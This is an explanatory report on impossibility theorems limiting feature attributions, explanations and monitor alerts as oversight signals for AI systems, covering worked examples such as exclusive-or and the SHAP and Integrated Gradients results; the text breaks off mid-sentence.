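# Impossibility theorems for AI explanations and oversight signals

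## What does an impossibility theorem about explanations or oversight signals say?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing of a certain kind can have every property on a list. The best-known example is from voting theory. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one collective ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Researchers in machine learning and statistics have since proved similar theorems about the information people use to supervise AI systems.

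In this report, an overseer is a person or institution that must judge or act on what an AI system does, such as a loan officer using a credit model, a hospital using a diagnostic system, a regulator, or a company team deciding whether to release a new model. Overseers can seldom check the system's work directly, so they rely on oversight signals. One such signal is an explanation, which might list the parts of a loan application that pushed the decision towards refusal. A risk score is a number assigned to a defendant or a payment, and a forecast gives the probability of a future event. A self-report is a model's own statement about how sure it is or how it reached an answer. An alert comes from a monitor, a second program that watches the AI system and flags suspicious behaviour.

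People want an explanation to match the model, be short enough to read, and stay the same when engineers retrain the model on the same data. They want a risk score to be accurate and treat groups alike. When a method fails to meet one of these requirements, the cause may be poor engineering, which more work can fix, or a conflict among the requirements, which forces the overseer to choose among them.

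### The parts of a theorem

Every theorem of this kind specifies a model class, the set of models it covers. The class represents what the overseer knows about the model in advance, and the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows this for gradient explanations, which measure how fast the output changes when each input feature changes slightly. If the overseer knows only that the model is differentiable, a gradient explanation adds nothing to what the prediction already reveals about the model's behaviour on other inputs. The explanation becomes informative if the overseer also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small.

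The next part of the theorem is a list of required properties, each formally defined. Papers on explanations often lack such definitions. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These labels are rough, since a manual check of 25 answers agreed with 88% of them. There is also no standard list of properties. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists seven desiderata, but notes that they overlap and that other authors divide them differently.

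The remaining part is the strength of the demand. A property may have to hold exactly or approximately, for every model or on average, on all inputs or on most. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, make a very strong demand of a very broad class. Their models are all systems that a computer can run, including those with random outputs. They call an explanation "completely faithful" if a fixed program can compute from it every output probability of the system, to any precision. They then prove that, for an input x, an output y and a completely faithful explanation e of the system's behaviour on x,

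−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2·log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the system gives to y, |e| is the length of the explanation e in characters, L is the length of the longest code for one character, and c is a constant. C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Anyone who has e can rebuild the system's probabilities and then specify y with about −log Q(y|x) more bits. Together, the explanation and those bits make a program that produces y from x, which cannot be shorter than C(y|x). So if the right outputs are complex and the system predicts them well, the explanation must be long.

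Suzuki and Wang conclude that overseers should give up complete faithfulness and ask for explanations of the parts that matter. That is sensible advice, but their inequality applies less widely than the class of models suggests. A short program can always produce a yes-or-no answer, so the bound is trivial for a system that only approves or refuses loans. It matters for long outputs such as essays, code and images. Even then, few overseers need every output probability to arbitrary precision.

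### A small theorem in full

Suppose a monitor watches payments that need two approvals. Let x1 be 1 if the manager has approved and 0 if not, and define x2 the same way for the auditor. The monitor raises an alert when exactly one of them has approved. This alert function is exclusive-or, which equals 1 at (0,1) and (1,0), and 0 at (0,0) and (1,1).

An additive explanation has the form g(x1, x2) = a + b·x1 + c·x2, a starting value plus a separate contribution from each feature. No such explanation is exact for exclusive-or. The values of g at the two inputs where the features agree add up to g(0,0) + g(1,1) = a + (a + b + c) = 2a + b + c. The values where they differ add up to g(0,1) + g(1,0) = (a + c) + (a + b) = 2a + b + c. These sums are equal whatever a, b and c are, but the corresponding sums for exclusive-or are 0 and 2.

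The model class here can be any set that contains exclusive-or, the required properties are additivity and exactness, and the demand is exactness on all four inputs. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses the same identity as a test. The test computes the gap D = f(1,1) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(0,0) for any function f of two binary features. If D is zero, a plane passes through all four values and f is additive. Otherwise, the size of D measures how far f is from additive, and for exclusive-or D = −2.

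Exclusive-or is a component of more ordinary functions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) points out that "and" and "or" are both exclusive-or combined with separate effects of the two features. For instance, x1 AND x2 equals (x1 + x2 − (x1 XOR x2)) / 2. Binary features are also less of a simplification than they seem, because methods such as SHAP, a widely used way of scoring features, keep or remove each feature of one fixed input, which turns any model into a function of binary switches.

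Rating features one at a time also fails for exclusive-or. If each feature is independently equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when only x1 or only x2 is known. In an experiment in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020), the built-in importance scores of a tree-based classifier trained on exclusive-or were 1 for one feature and 0 for the other, although the two features play the same role in the function.

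### Three ways out

**Restricting the models** to additive ones makes D zero, so an exact additive explanation exists. But an additive monitor cannot compute exclusive-or, so it will handle some payments wrongly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea at a much larger scale, narrowing the set of nearly equally good models that training could produce while training is under way.

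One option is to accept some error. The constant explanation g = 1/2 is off by 1/2 on every input, and no additive explanation has a smaller worst error. If e is the explanation minus the true value, the identity above gives e(0,0) + e(1,1) − e(0,1) − e(1,0) = 2, so at least one of the four errors must be 1/2 or more in size. The same argument shows that the smallest possible worst error for any function of two binary features is |D|/4, which is 1/4 for "and".

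Replacing "equal" with "nearly equal" is a relaxation, a weakened version of a requirement, and a requirement can usually be relaxed in more than one way. The explanation x1 + x2 is right on three inputs out of four and off by 2 on the last. Its average error is 1/2, the same as the constant's, and the identity rules out anything lower. An overseer who fears a rare large mistake will prefer the constant, while one who mostly sees payments with at most one approval will prefer x1 + x2. The combination of properties and error rates an overseer chooses is called an operating point, and the mathematics alone does not determine which one to choose.

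**Give more information.** Add an interaction term, and x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 is exact everywhere.

| x1 | x2 | exclusive-or | constant 1/2 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) compare two attribution methods on a neural network that computes exclusive-or. Integrated Gradients, a standard method, gives identical scores for the inputs (0,0) and (1,1). Their extension of it, which also scores pairs of features, distinguishes the two inputs. At (1,1), it shows that each feature would raise the output on its own but that the two cancel in combination.

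The extra information makes the explanation longer, since thirty features have 435 pairs, and pairs may still not be enough. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three binary features are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any sum of terms that each involve at most two features has the same total over the four odd inputs as over the four even ones, but the true totals are 4 and 0. The worst error is therefore at least 1/2 again, so all the pairwise terms together do no better than the constant. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) shows that a standard pairwise index gives every pair a value of plus or minus 1/4 in this case, though the function contains only a three-way interaction.

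The exclusive-or proof requires a single formula to cover all four inputs. Without this requirement, the overseer could use x2 when x1 is 0 and 1 − x2 when x1 is 1, and each formula would be exact where it applies. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) makes this requirement explicit and calls it consistency. In its example, a doctor's AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and credits three test results with 1, 1 and 2 units. The doctor asks what the system would recommend without the third result and expects 2 units. The system recommends 3 and now credits the other two results with 1.5 each. The credits in each explanation sum to the recommended dose, but the doctor could not have used the first explanation to predict the second.

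Their general theorem has a short proof. Suppose explanations must come from a simpler class of functions, and the model lies outside it. If the explanation is the same function for every input and matches the model on every input, it is the model, which contradicts the assumption. Zhang and colleagues then relax consistency slightly and measure the remaining error. On text and image data, their methods had errors up to 31.8 times lower than those of alternative techniques.

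A limit stated as a formula can serve as a design rule. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) requires three things of any such limit: a boundary that a designer can compute beforehand, a measured loss from crossing it, and an instruction for what to do once it is crossed. Exclusive-or fits these requirements well, with a boundary at D = 0, a loss of |D|/4, and an instruction to add the interaction term.

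Most theorems rule out one combination of properties and leave the rest unexplored. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) covers the other combinations too, for explanations that describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. It identifies seven incompatible sets of three or four axioms. For every combination that these sets and the logical links between axioms do not rule out, it proves that some method satisfies it. All seven sets include Success, the axiom that the method must return an explanation, so a method that may return none avoids all seven conflicts.

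### Statistical terms

The theorems on scores, forecasts and alerts use a few statistical terms. To illustrate them, suppose a monitor checks 1,000 actions by an AI agent, 100 of them harmful. It flags 80 of the harmful actions and 90 of the 900 harmless ones.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of cases that are truly positive (here, harmful) | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of positive cases that the monitor flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
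| False negative rate | Share of positive cases that it misses | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Specificity | Share of negative cases that it leaves alone | 810 of 900, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of negative cases that it flags | 90 of 900, or 10% |
| Calibration | Events given probability p happen in a share p of cases | Of 200 actions scored 0.3, 60 are harmful |
| Proper scoring rule | A score for one forecast whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief | Under a squared-error penalty, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1 |

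How far to trust an alert depends on the base rate of harmful actions as well as the monitor's error rates. This monitor raises 170 alerts, of which 80, or 47%, are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 actions were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, there would be 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% would be correct.

A monitor can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which actions to inspect, as it would be in this example if it gave every action a 10% chance of harm. Some natural penalties are not proper scoring rules. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting it and only 0.30 by reporting 1, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

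### "Complete" and "faithful"

The word "complete" has three technical meanings in these theorems. A feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution, is usually called complete if the numbers add up to the output minus its average over a baseline. This is sum completeness, also called "efficiency" or "local accuracy". A ranking of features is complete if it orders every pair, with no ties, which is ranking completeness. Two features that each contribute 0.2 to a total of 0.4 satisfy sum completeness but not ranking completeness, because they tie. The third meaning applies to a calibration measure, a formula that assigns a sequence of forecasts an error for being miscalibrated. The measure is complete if correct forecasts get a low error, and "sound" if wrong ones get a high error. Outside the theorems, Moshkovitz and colleagues use the word more loosely, calling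 an explanation complete if it covers enough of the model's behaviour for its purpose. A highlighted lesion on a mammogram may not do this if the radiologist had already found it.

"Faithful" always means some kind of agreement between an explanation and a model, but the kind varies from one theorem to the next. Suzuki and Wang use a strict sense that involves every output probability. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is larger. An overseer given such a ranking can still be unable to reproduce a single output. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) uses "explanatory faithfulness" for how well an explanation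 fits a model. Experimenters use different tests of faithfulness, which involve scrambling the model, perturbing its inputs or retraining it. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that one method can pass some of these tests and fail others. A proof that "faithful" explanations are impossible therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

### Why there is no master theorem

These results come from separate fields, including explainable AI, the statistics of risk assessment, forecasting and computability theory. They are similar enough to suggest a common source, and Caraker and colleagues looked for one. Their own theorem concerns strongly correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in lending data. Retraining the same model can reverse the order of two such features, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, identical for all of them, and free of ties.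 They liken this to the fairness theorem on risk scores, under which calibration and equal error rates conflict when groups have different base rates. They worked out the comparison with Arrow's theorem in more detail.

The paper sets up an abstract problem that covers both its own theorem and Arrow's. A rule must produce a consensus order from a collection of "instances", each with its own preferred order of some alternatives. In Arrow's theorem the instances are voters and the alternatives are candidates, while in the paper's they are models and features. But in the paper's theorem, stability, the requirement that the ranking not change with retraining, forces the rule to return one fixed order whatever the instances prefer. A fixed order obviously cannot agree with two instances that disagree. Arrow's result is much deeper, because his rule may take every voter's ballot into account and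 still cannot meet his conditions. However, Arrow's setting has no counterpart to the paper's calculations of how severe the instability is for different kinds of model, or to its remedy of averaging attributions over many trained models.

Caraker and colleagues judged that the shared framework yields "a one-line observation, not a theorem". They say the two results share a tension between respecting individual views and producing a single ranking, which they consider only a useful heuristic. Guo has had somewhat more success in combining limits, but only piecemeal. The thesis catalogues sixteen limits, each with its own proof. Two combinations of these limits have proofs, one attempt to combine them ended in an obstruction, and four pairings between fields remain open.

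## Can feature attributions tell an overseer how a nonlinear model will behave?

Overseers often use feature attributions to predict how a model will behave. If an attribution method gives an applicant's income a large positive score in a credit model, a loan officer may say that a higher income would help. If it gives the hospital's watermark a score of zero in an X-ray classifier, an auditor may conclude that the classifier ignores watermarks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is reliable for a neural network if the scores come from SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

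### Three ways to score features

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input x. It depends only on how the model f behaves right next to x. The other two methods compare x with a baseline. The baseline is either a single input, such as an all-black image, or a distribution of inputs, such as the training data.

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to x and accumulates the slope in feature j along the way:

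IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂_j f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where ∂_j f is the slope in feature j. If the baseline is a distribution, the method averages over x′.

SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts at a baseline input and switches the features one at a time to their values in the input x. The score of feature j is the change in output when j switches, averaged over every order of switching and over the choice of baseline.

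A model that multiplies two features has gradient (3, 2) at x = (2, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), SHAP gives each feature a score of 3. Switching the first feature from its baseline value to its input value changes nothing if the second is still 0, but raises the output from 0 to 6 if the second has already been switched to 3. SHAP averages these two effects, and the same calculation applies to the second feature. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores with the same baseline.

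These scores add up to 6, the output minus the baseline output, as sum completeness requires. The gradient's scores add up to 5. SHAP always has sum completeness, and Integrated Gradients has it for sufficiently smooth models. Both methods are also linear in a mild sense that Bilodeau and colleagues define. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

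### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat using an attribution as a statistical test. The overseer picks a feature, a radius δ, and two hypotheses about how the output behaves as that feature moves by up to δ and the others stay fixed. For recourse, which means advising someone how to get a better decision, the hypotheses could be that the output rises and that it falls. For a spurious feature, one that shouldn't affect the output, they could be that the output stays flat and that it changes. The overseer must choose between the hypotheses using only the attributions, but may use any decision rule, including a randomized one.

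Specificity is then the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken for whichever model in the class gives the lowest value. For every method with sum completeness and linearity, and every decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

An overseer can reach this limit without the attributions by rejecting the first hypothesis at random with probability τ, which gives specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity τ. So no method of using the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

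The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of radius δ, and one distant training example is enough for that. It also assumes that the model class contains functions that follow either hypothesis near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z), meet this second assumption because a large enough one can compute any continuous piecewise linear function. The theorem therefore applies to an overseer who knows only that the model is a neural network of reasonable size.

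### Why the proof works

When a model f has a single feature, sum completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the mean of f over the baseline distribution. We consider four models at x = 0.5, with a baseline uniform on [−1, 1].

| Model | Formula for z ≤ 0 | Formula for z ≥ 0 | Output near 0.5 | Baseline mean | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z | z | rises | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 + 3z | 1 − z | falls | 0 | 0.5 |
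| C | 0.5 + 2z | 0.5 | stays flat | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | −z | z | rises | 0.5 | 0 |

Models A, B and C get the same score but behave in three different ways. A and D get different scores even though they are identical around the input. These functions are all ordinary. For example, a network with two ReLU units computes B as 1 − max(0, z) − 3·max(0, −z).

Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Suppose the model applies A or B to one feature and ignores all the others. That feature gets a score of 0.5 and the rest get 0, so the two models have the same scores. If an overseer who sees these scores rejects "rises" with probability τ, specificity is at most 1 − τ because of model A, and sensitivity is at most τ because of model B. The general proof changes the slope of a linear piece of the model outside the neighbourhood until the baseline mean has the required value, which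 works for any two local behaviours and any score.

Bilodeau and colleagues grant that every summary loses information, so some pair of models will always share an explanation. Their result is stronger because the matching models differ in whatever respect the overseer asks about.

Model D shows that trusting a score of zero is dangerous. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. A criterion is either on or off, and the theorem covers features with a continuous range, but on/off features can cause the same problem. In exclusive-or at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the effects cancel as described earlier and both features get a SHAP score of 0, yet changing either one changes the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026)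 has examples in which the only relevant feature gets a score of 0 and the irrelevant features get nonzero scores. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces such failures to SHAP's rule for what a model outputs when features are missing, not to Shapley values themselves. A different rule can avoid the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues only if the scores violate sum completeness or linearity as defined here.

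### What the theorem does not say

Some later papers misreport this result. Caraker and colleagues write that Bilodeau and colleagues prove that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The paper proves that SHAP has both properties. In a sum of one-feature functions, switching feature j changes the output by the same amount whatever order the features are switched in, so its score depends on f_j alone. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) restates Lloyd Shapley's theorem that Shapley values are the only payouts that have sum completeness and linearity, treat interchangeable players equally, and give nothing to players who contribute nothing. The impossibility arises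 only when the overseer also wants the scores to reveal local behaviour.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show a real contradiction close to the misreported one. Sum completeness is inconsistent if it does not specify a baseline, because one list of scores has only one total, which cannot equal f(x) − f(x′) for every baseline x′ unless the model is constant.

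A reader who mistakenly believes that the two axioms conflict might drop one and consider the problem solved, but the theorem guarantees nothing about methods that violate either axiom.

### How often attributions mislead

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analyze an average case. They use models of the form f(z) = a·zⁿ − z, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from the standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is na − 1. If the baseline has mean 0 and its n-th power has mean m, the attribution is a(1 − m) − 1. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs when a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). For m between 1/2 and 1, the probability of this is between 1/4 and 1/2.

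For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope and the attribution then have opposite signs for about 31% of models. One such model is z² − z, which has slope 1 at z = 1 but an attribution of −0.64.

The paper's statement of this result omits the condition that the baseline has mean 0, but the proof relies on it. With n = 2 and the baseline fixed at 0.9, the signs disagree for fewer than 1% of models, because a baseline so close to the input makes the attribution nearly proportional to the slope.

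In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by 10% of its range. The recourse task was to determine whether the output was higher on average above the feature's current value or below it. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases.

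SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input). On images, every method performed about as well as random guessing.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the recourse test took a high score as a sign that the output rises with the feature. In a linear model with weight w_j, the SHAP score is w_j times the difference between x_j and its baseline average. If an applicant's income is below average, the score is negative even though more income would help. Judging by the sign would therefore fail for about half of all inputs, although dividing the score by the difference gives the weight exactly. This sign problem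 may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average input as its baseline than with every feature at its minimum, where the difference is never negative. Practitioners do judge by the sign, so the warning is useful, but the tabular results combine errors from reading the scores this way with errors in the scores themselves. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every decision rule, including one that divides the score by the difference.

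The image experiments examined single pixels, which seldom matter alone. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that people can still recognise a bicycle when any one pixel is missing.

### Smoother models and smaller questions

Linear models cause no trouble, as the division by distance shows. For models that are nearly linear, Taimeskhanov and Garreau give a bound. They consider inputs between 0 and 1 and methods with sum completeness for a fixed baseline x′, a somewhat stronger form of linearity, and a score of 0 for any feature the model never uses. The scores must also change by at most L times the largest change in the model's output. Every such method gives the gradient at x multiplied by x − x′, plus an error of at most

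L·d·M/2,

where d is the number of features and M is the model's largest curvature. For a linear model, M is 0 and the error disappears.

An overseer who knows that M is small can therefore recover approximate slopes from SHAP-like scores. A bound on curvature also made gradient explanations informative in the result described earlier. But models B, C and D have a sharp bend at 0, and M grows without limit as a smooth curve gets closer to a sharp bend, so the bound is not useful for a ReLU network. Taimeskhanov and Garreau treat their theorem as a criticism of the axioms, since methods that imitate the gradient may have the same faults.

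The gradient has a clear advantage on very local questions. Suppose the overseer asks whether moving a feature by up to δ changes the output by at most εδ/2 or by more than εδ. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that an overseer using the gradient can answer with specificity and sensitivity of 1 if δ is small enough, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still be no better than guessing. How small δ must be depends on the model, because their proof chooses it according to how quickly the slope near x approaches its value at x, which an overseer would not normally know. If the overseer knows a bound M on the curvature, then by Taylor's theorem any δ up to ε/(2M) is small enough.

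The gradient also fails for larger changes. An applicant who wants to know the effect of doubling their income learns little from the slope at their current income.

### One number per feature is too few

Srinivas and Fleuret found an earlier conflict, between completeness and what they call weak dependence on the input. A piecewise linear model divides its inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. Weak dependence requires an attribution to be the same throughout a region, as the gradient is. This conflicts directly with sum completeness, because the scores have the same total throughout the region while the output they should account for varies.

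Their own definition of completeness is broader and requires only that a fixed formula can recover the output from the input and its scores. The difficulty remains because a linear function of D features has D slopes and a constant term, while the attribution has only D scores.

Their example is a model that computes x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

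| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the second region, where x₁ has three times the effect of x₂. The first region still affects the scores because the path from the baseline crosses it. Srinivas and Fleuret resolve the conflict with "full-gradients", which add a score for each bias, the constant that a unit inside the network adds to its input. Together, the input and bias scores recover the output exactly and also satisfy weak dependence, but the overseer then has to interpret a score for every bias in the network.

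Single-feature scores also work poorly when features act together. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose predictions are sums of contributions from features or groups of features. One of its examples is the product of d binary features, all equal to 1. Deleting any one or more of them lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores of the deleted features should always add up to 1. With two features scored a and b, the errors for the three possible deletions are |1 − a|, |1 − b| and |1 − a − b|. Since (1 − a) + (1 − b) − (1 − a − b) = 1, these errors must total at least 1. The paper calls such features "correlated" because the function multiplies them, whether or not they are correlated in the data.

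They calculated the smallest possible total error for up to 20 features and conjectured that it grows exponentially. The average error per deletion can still be small, because the number of possible deletions doubles with every added feature and grows faster than the total error. With 20 features, giving each a contribution of 1/10 leads to an average error of only about 0.18 per deletion. But in the simplest case, deleting one feature, the same contributions imply that the output falls by 0.1, when it actually falls by 1.

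Attributing contributions to groups of features can remove this error. If all the features form one group with a contribution of 1, and that contribution counts as lost when any member is deleted, there is no error. You et al. prove more generally that a polynomial whose terms involve m distinct sets of features needs at most m groups. Finding the right groups is difficult. Their method learns up to 20 groups for each input. On a set of photographs, its error rate was 26.7%, the lowest of the self-explaining methods they compared, but the original network's error rate was 9.7%.

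### Asking the model directly

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that an explanation is a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset, and is useful only if people know what question it answers. In their view most attributions fail this test, because methods described as measuring "importance" give very different results. A SHAP score does answer a specific question, which is how much of the difference between an output and the baseline average to assign to a feature, but few overseers ask that question.

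Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend that the overseer first define the task and then use a method that optimises for it directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) say that their method in *Matryoshka Attribution* does this. It learns an order of importance for a language model's internal components by minimising a loss that the user chooses. They argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to it, partly because adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged, so the axioms do not constrain the method. They are right, but the method could still fail, and only tests on the chosen task can show whether it works.

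For a question about one feature, the overseer can often skip attributions and run the model on changed inputs. Suppose that as a feature increases by up to δ, the output either never exceeds its present value or exceeds it by at least ε somewhere. Suppose also that the output changes by at most L per unit of input. The test that Bilodeau and colleagues propose tries n random increases and raises an alarm if any output is above the present value. It never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

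1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

An output that reaches ε at some point must stay above 0 for a distance of ε/L on either side. The points within that distance make up a share 2ε/(Lδ) of the range, so each random try has that chance of hitting one.

The formula doesn't account for peaks at the edge of the range, which have only one side, so the share is halved. Edge peaks are common, since any output that keeps rising has one. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 5 queries for a sensitivity of 90%, but a peak at the edge needs 11. Evenly spaced queries are better. In this example, three of them, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 of the range, detect the rise with certainty.

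The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change at once. For ten pixels and the same values of L, ε and δ, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random queries give a sensitivity of over 90%. If the peak is in a corner, where all ten pixels have changed by the full amount, the number is about 22 million. A grid with three values per pixel needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries and misses nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the model, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features, however the queries are chosen. The overseer also needs a trustworthy value of L, since a model that changes faster than assumed could have a peak between the grid points.

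## How simple must a model be for a short explanation to inform?

The query test in the last section works only if the overseer knows how fast the model's output can change. Explanations need the same kind of background knowledge to be informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, by Eric Günther, Balázs Szabados and colleagues, works out how much knowledge is enough for four common ways of explaining a single prediction. The results below are from the 30 November 2026 version.

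### Counting what an explanation rules out

The framework starts from F, the set of models the overseer considers possible. The overseer learns the prediction f(x₀) for an input x₀ and rules out every model with a different output there, which leaves a smaller set, F_predict. The overseer then rules out every remaining model that the explanation would not fit at x₀, which leaves F_explain.

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model in F_predict, which is a very weak condition. Suppose the overseer knows the model is a decision tree with at most three levels of yes-or-no splits. Such a tree is piecewise constant, so its gradient is 0 except on the boundary of a split, where it does not exist. A reported gradient of 0 therefore rules out the trees with a split exactly at x₀. But moving that split very slightly produces a permitted tree with the same outputs on any random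 sample, so the overseer has learned nothing useful.

Günther and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, which the tree's gradient lacks. For n randomly drawn inputs, they compare the combinations of outputs that models in F_predict could give with those that models in F_explain could give. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, F_predict allows some combination that F_explain does not.

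How informative an explanation is depends on what the overseer already knows about the model. If the overseer knows only that the model is linear, the prediction and gradient together determine the whole function, so the gradient is highly informative. If the overseer also knows that every slope equals 1, the gradient adds nothing. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative, whatever the overseer already knows.

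### Four kinds of explanation

Besides gradients and SHAP, the paper covers anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments", together with its precision. The precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as x₀. A counterfactual is an input with a different label from x₀. A strong counterfactual is the closest such input to x₀, while a weak one can be any such input and is what practical search methods return.

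| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with bounded slopes | A function with bounded slopes and bounded curvature |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of depth at most K |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of depth at most K |
| Anchor, precision 100% | – | A tree, whatever its depth |
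| Weak counterfactual | Any tree, continuous function or differentiable function | A tree of depth at most K, or a function that changes by at most L per unit of distance, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
| Strong counterfactual | – | Any tree, continuous function or differentiable function |

The paper's abstract calls counterfactuals and anchors uninformative for complex models without mentioning the exceptions. These exceptions matter because a strong counterfactual and an anchor with 100% precision each give the overseer a whole region where the label is certain.

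SHAP remains uninformative even for sums of one-feature trees, where it recovers each feature's contribution at x₀ exactly (minus its average). A tree of unlimited depth can still output a different value right next to x₀. The theorem for trees, which restricts outputs to between −1 and 1, needs one exception that the paper doesn't mention. If a tree outputs 1 everywhere, all its SHAP scores are 0, and sum completeness then implies that the average output is 1. Since no output can exceed 1, the overseer knows the output almost everywhere.

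SHAP can fail to inform even when the model is simple. Suppose two features are always equal in the data. SHAP still combines the value of one with different values of the other, so its scores depend on outputs for inputs that never occur. The paper considers functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid and have an average output of 0. For these functions, when two features are always equal, any possible SHAP scores are compatible with any possible outputs on the real data.

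### Why a gradient is not enough

The proof for gradients is easiest to follow with one feature. Suppose the overseer knows that the model's slope changes continuously and stays between −2 and 2. The true model f has slope 1 at x₀, and another model g has the same output there but slope −1. We need to show that a reported slope of 1 does not rule out g's outputs on a random sample.

1. Draw the sample. With probability 1, no sample point is exactly x₀, so there is a gap between x₀ and the nearest one.
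2. Within a very short interval around x₀, of width w, bend g so that its slope at x₀ becomes 1. The slope changes by at most 2, so the curve moves by at most 2w.
3. Bring the curve back to g before it reaches the nearest sample point. If w is small enough, this needs only a tiny change in slope, so every slope stays below 2.
4. The new function has the reported output and slope at x₀, so it belongs to F_explain. At every sample point it equals g.

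The argument works for any g and almost any sample, so F_explain permits every combination of outputs that F_predict does. The paper's proof of this case instead adds a small sine wave to g. The wave's slope alternates between positive and negative and can exceed the limit, a problem the bend described here avoids.

A bound on curvature blocks the second step, because the slope can no longer turn from −1 to 1 in an arbitrarily short interval. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, a model with slope s at x₀ satisfies

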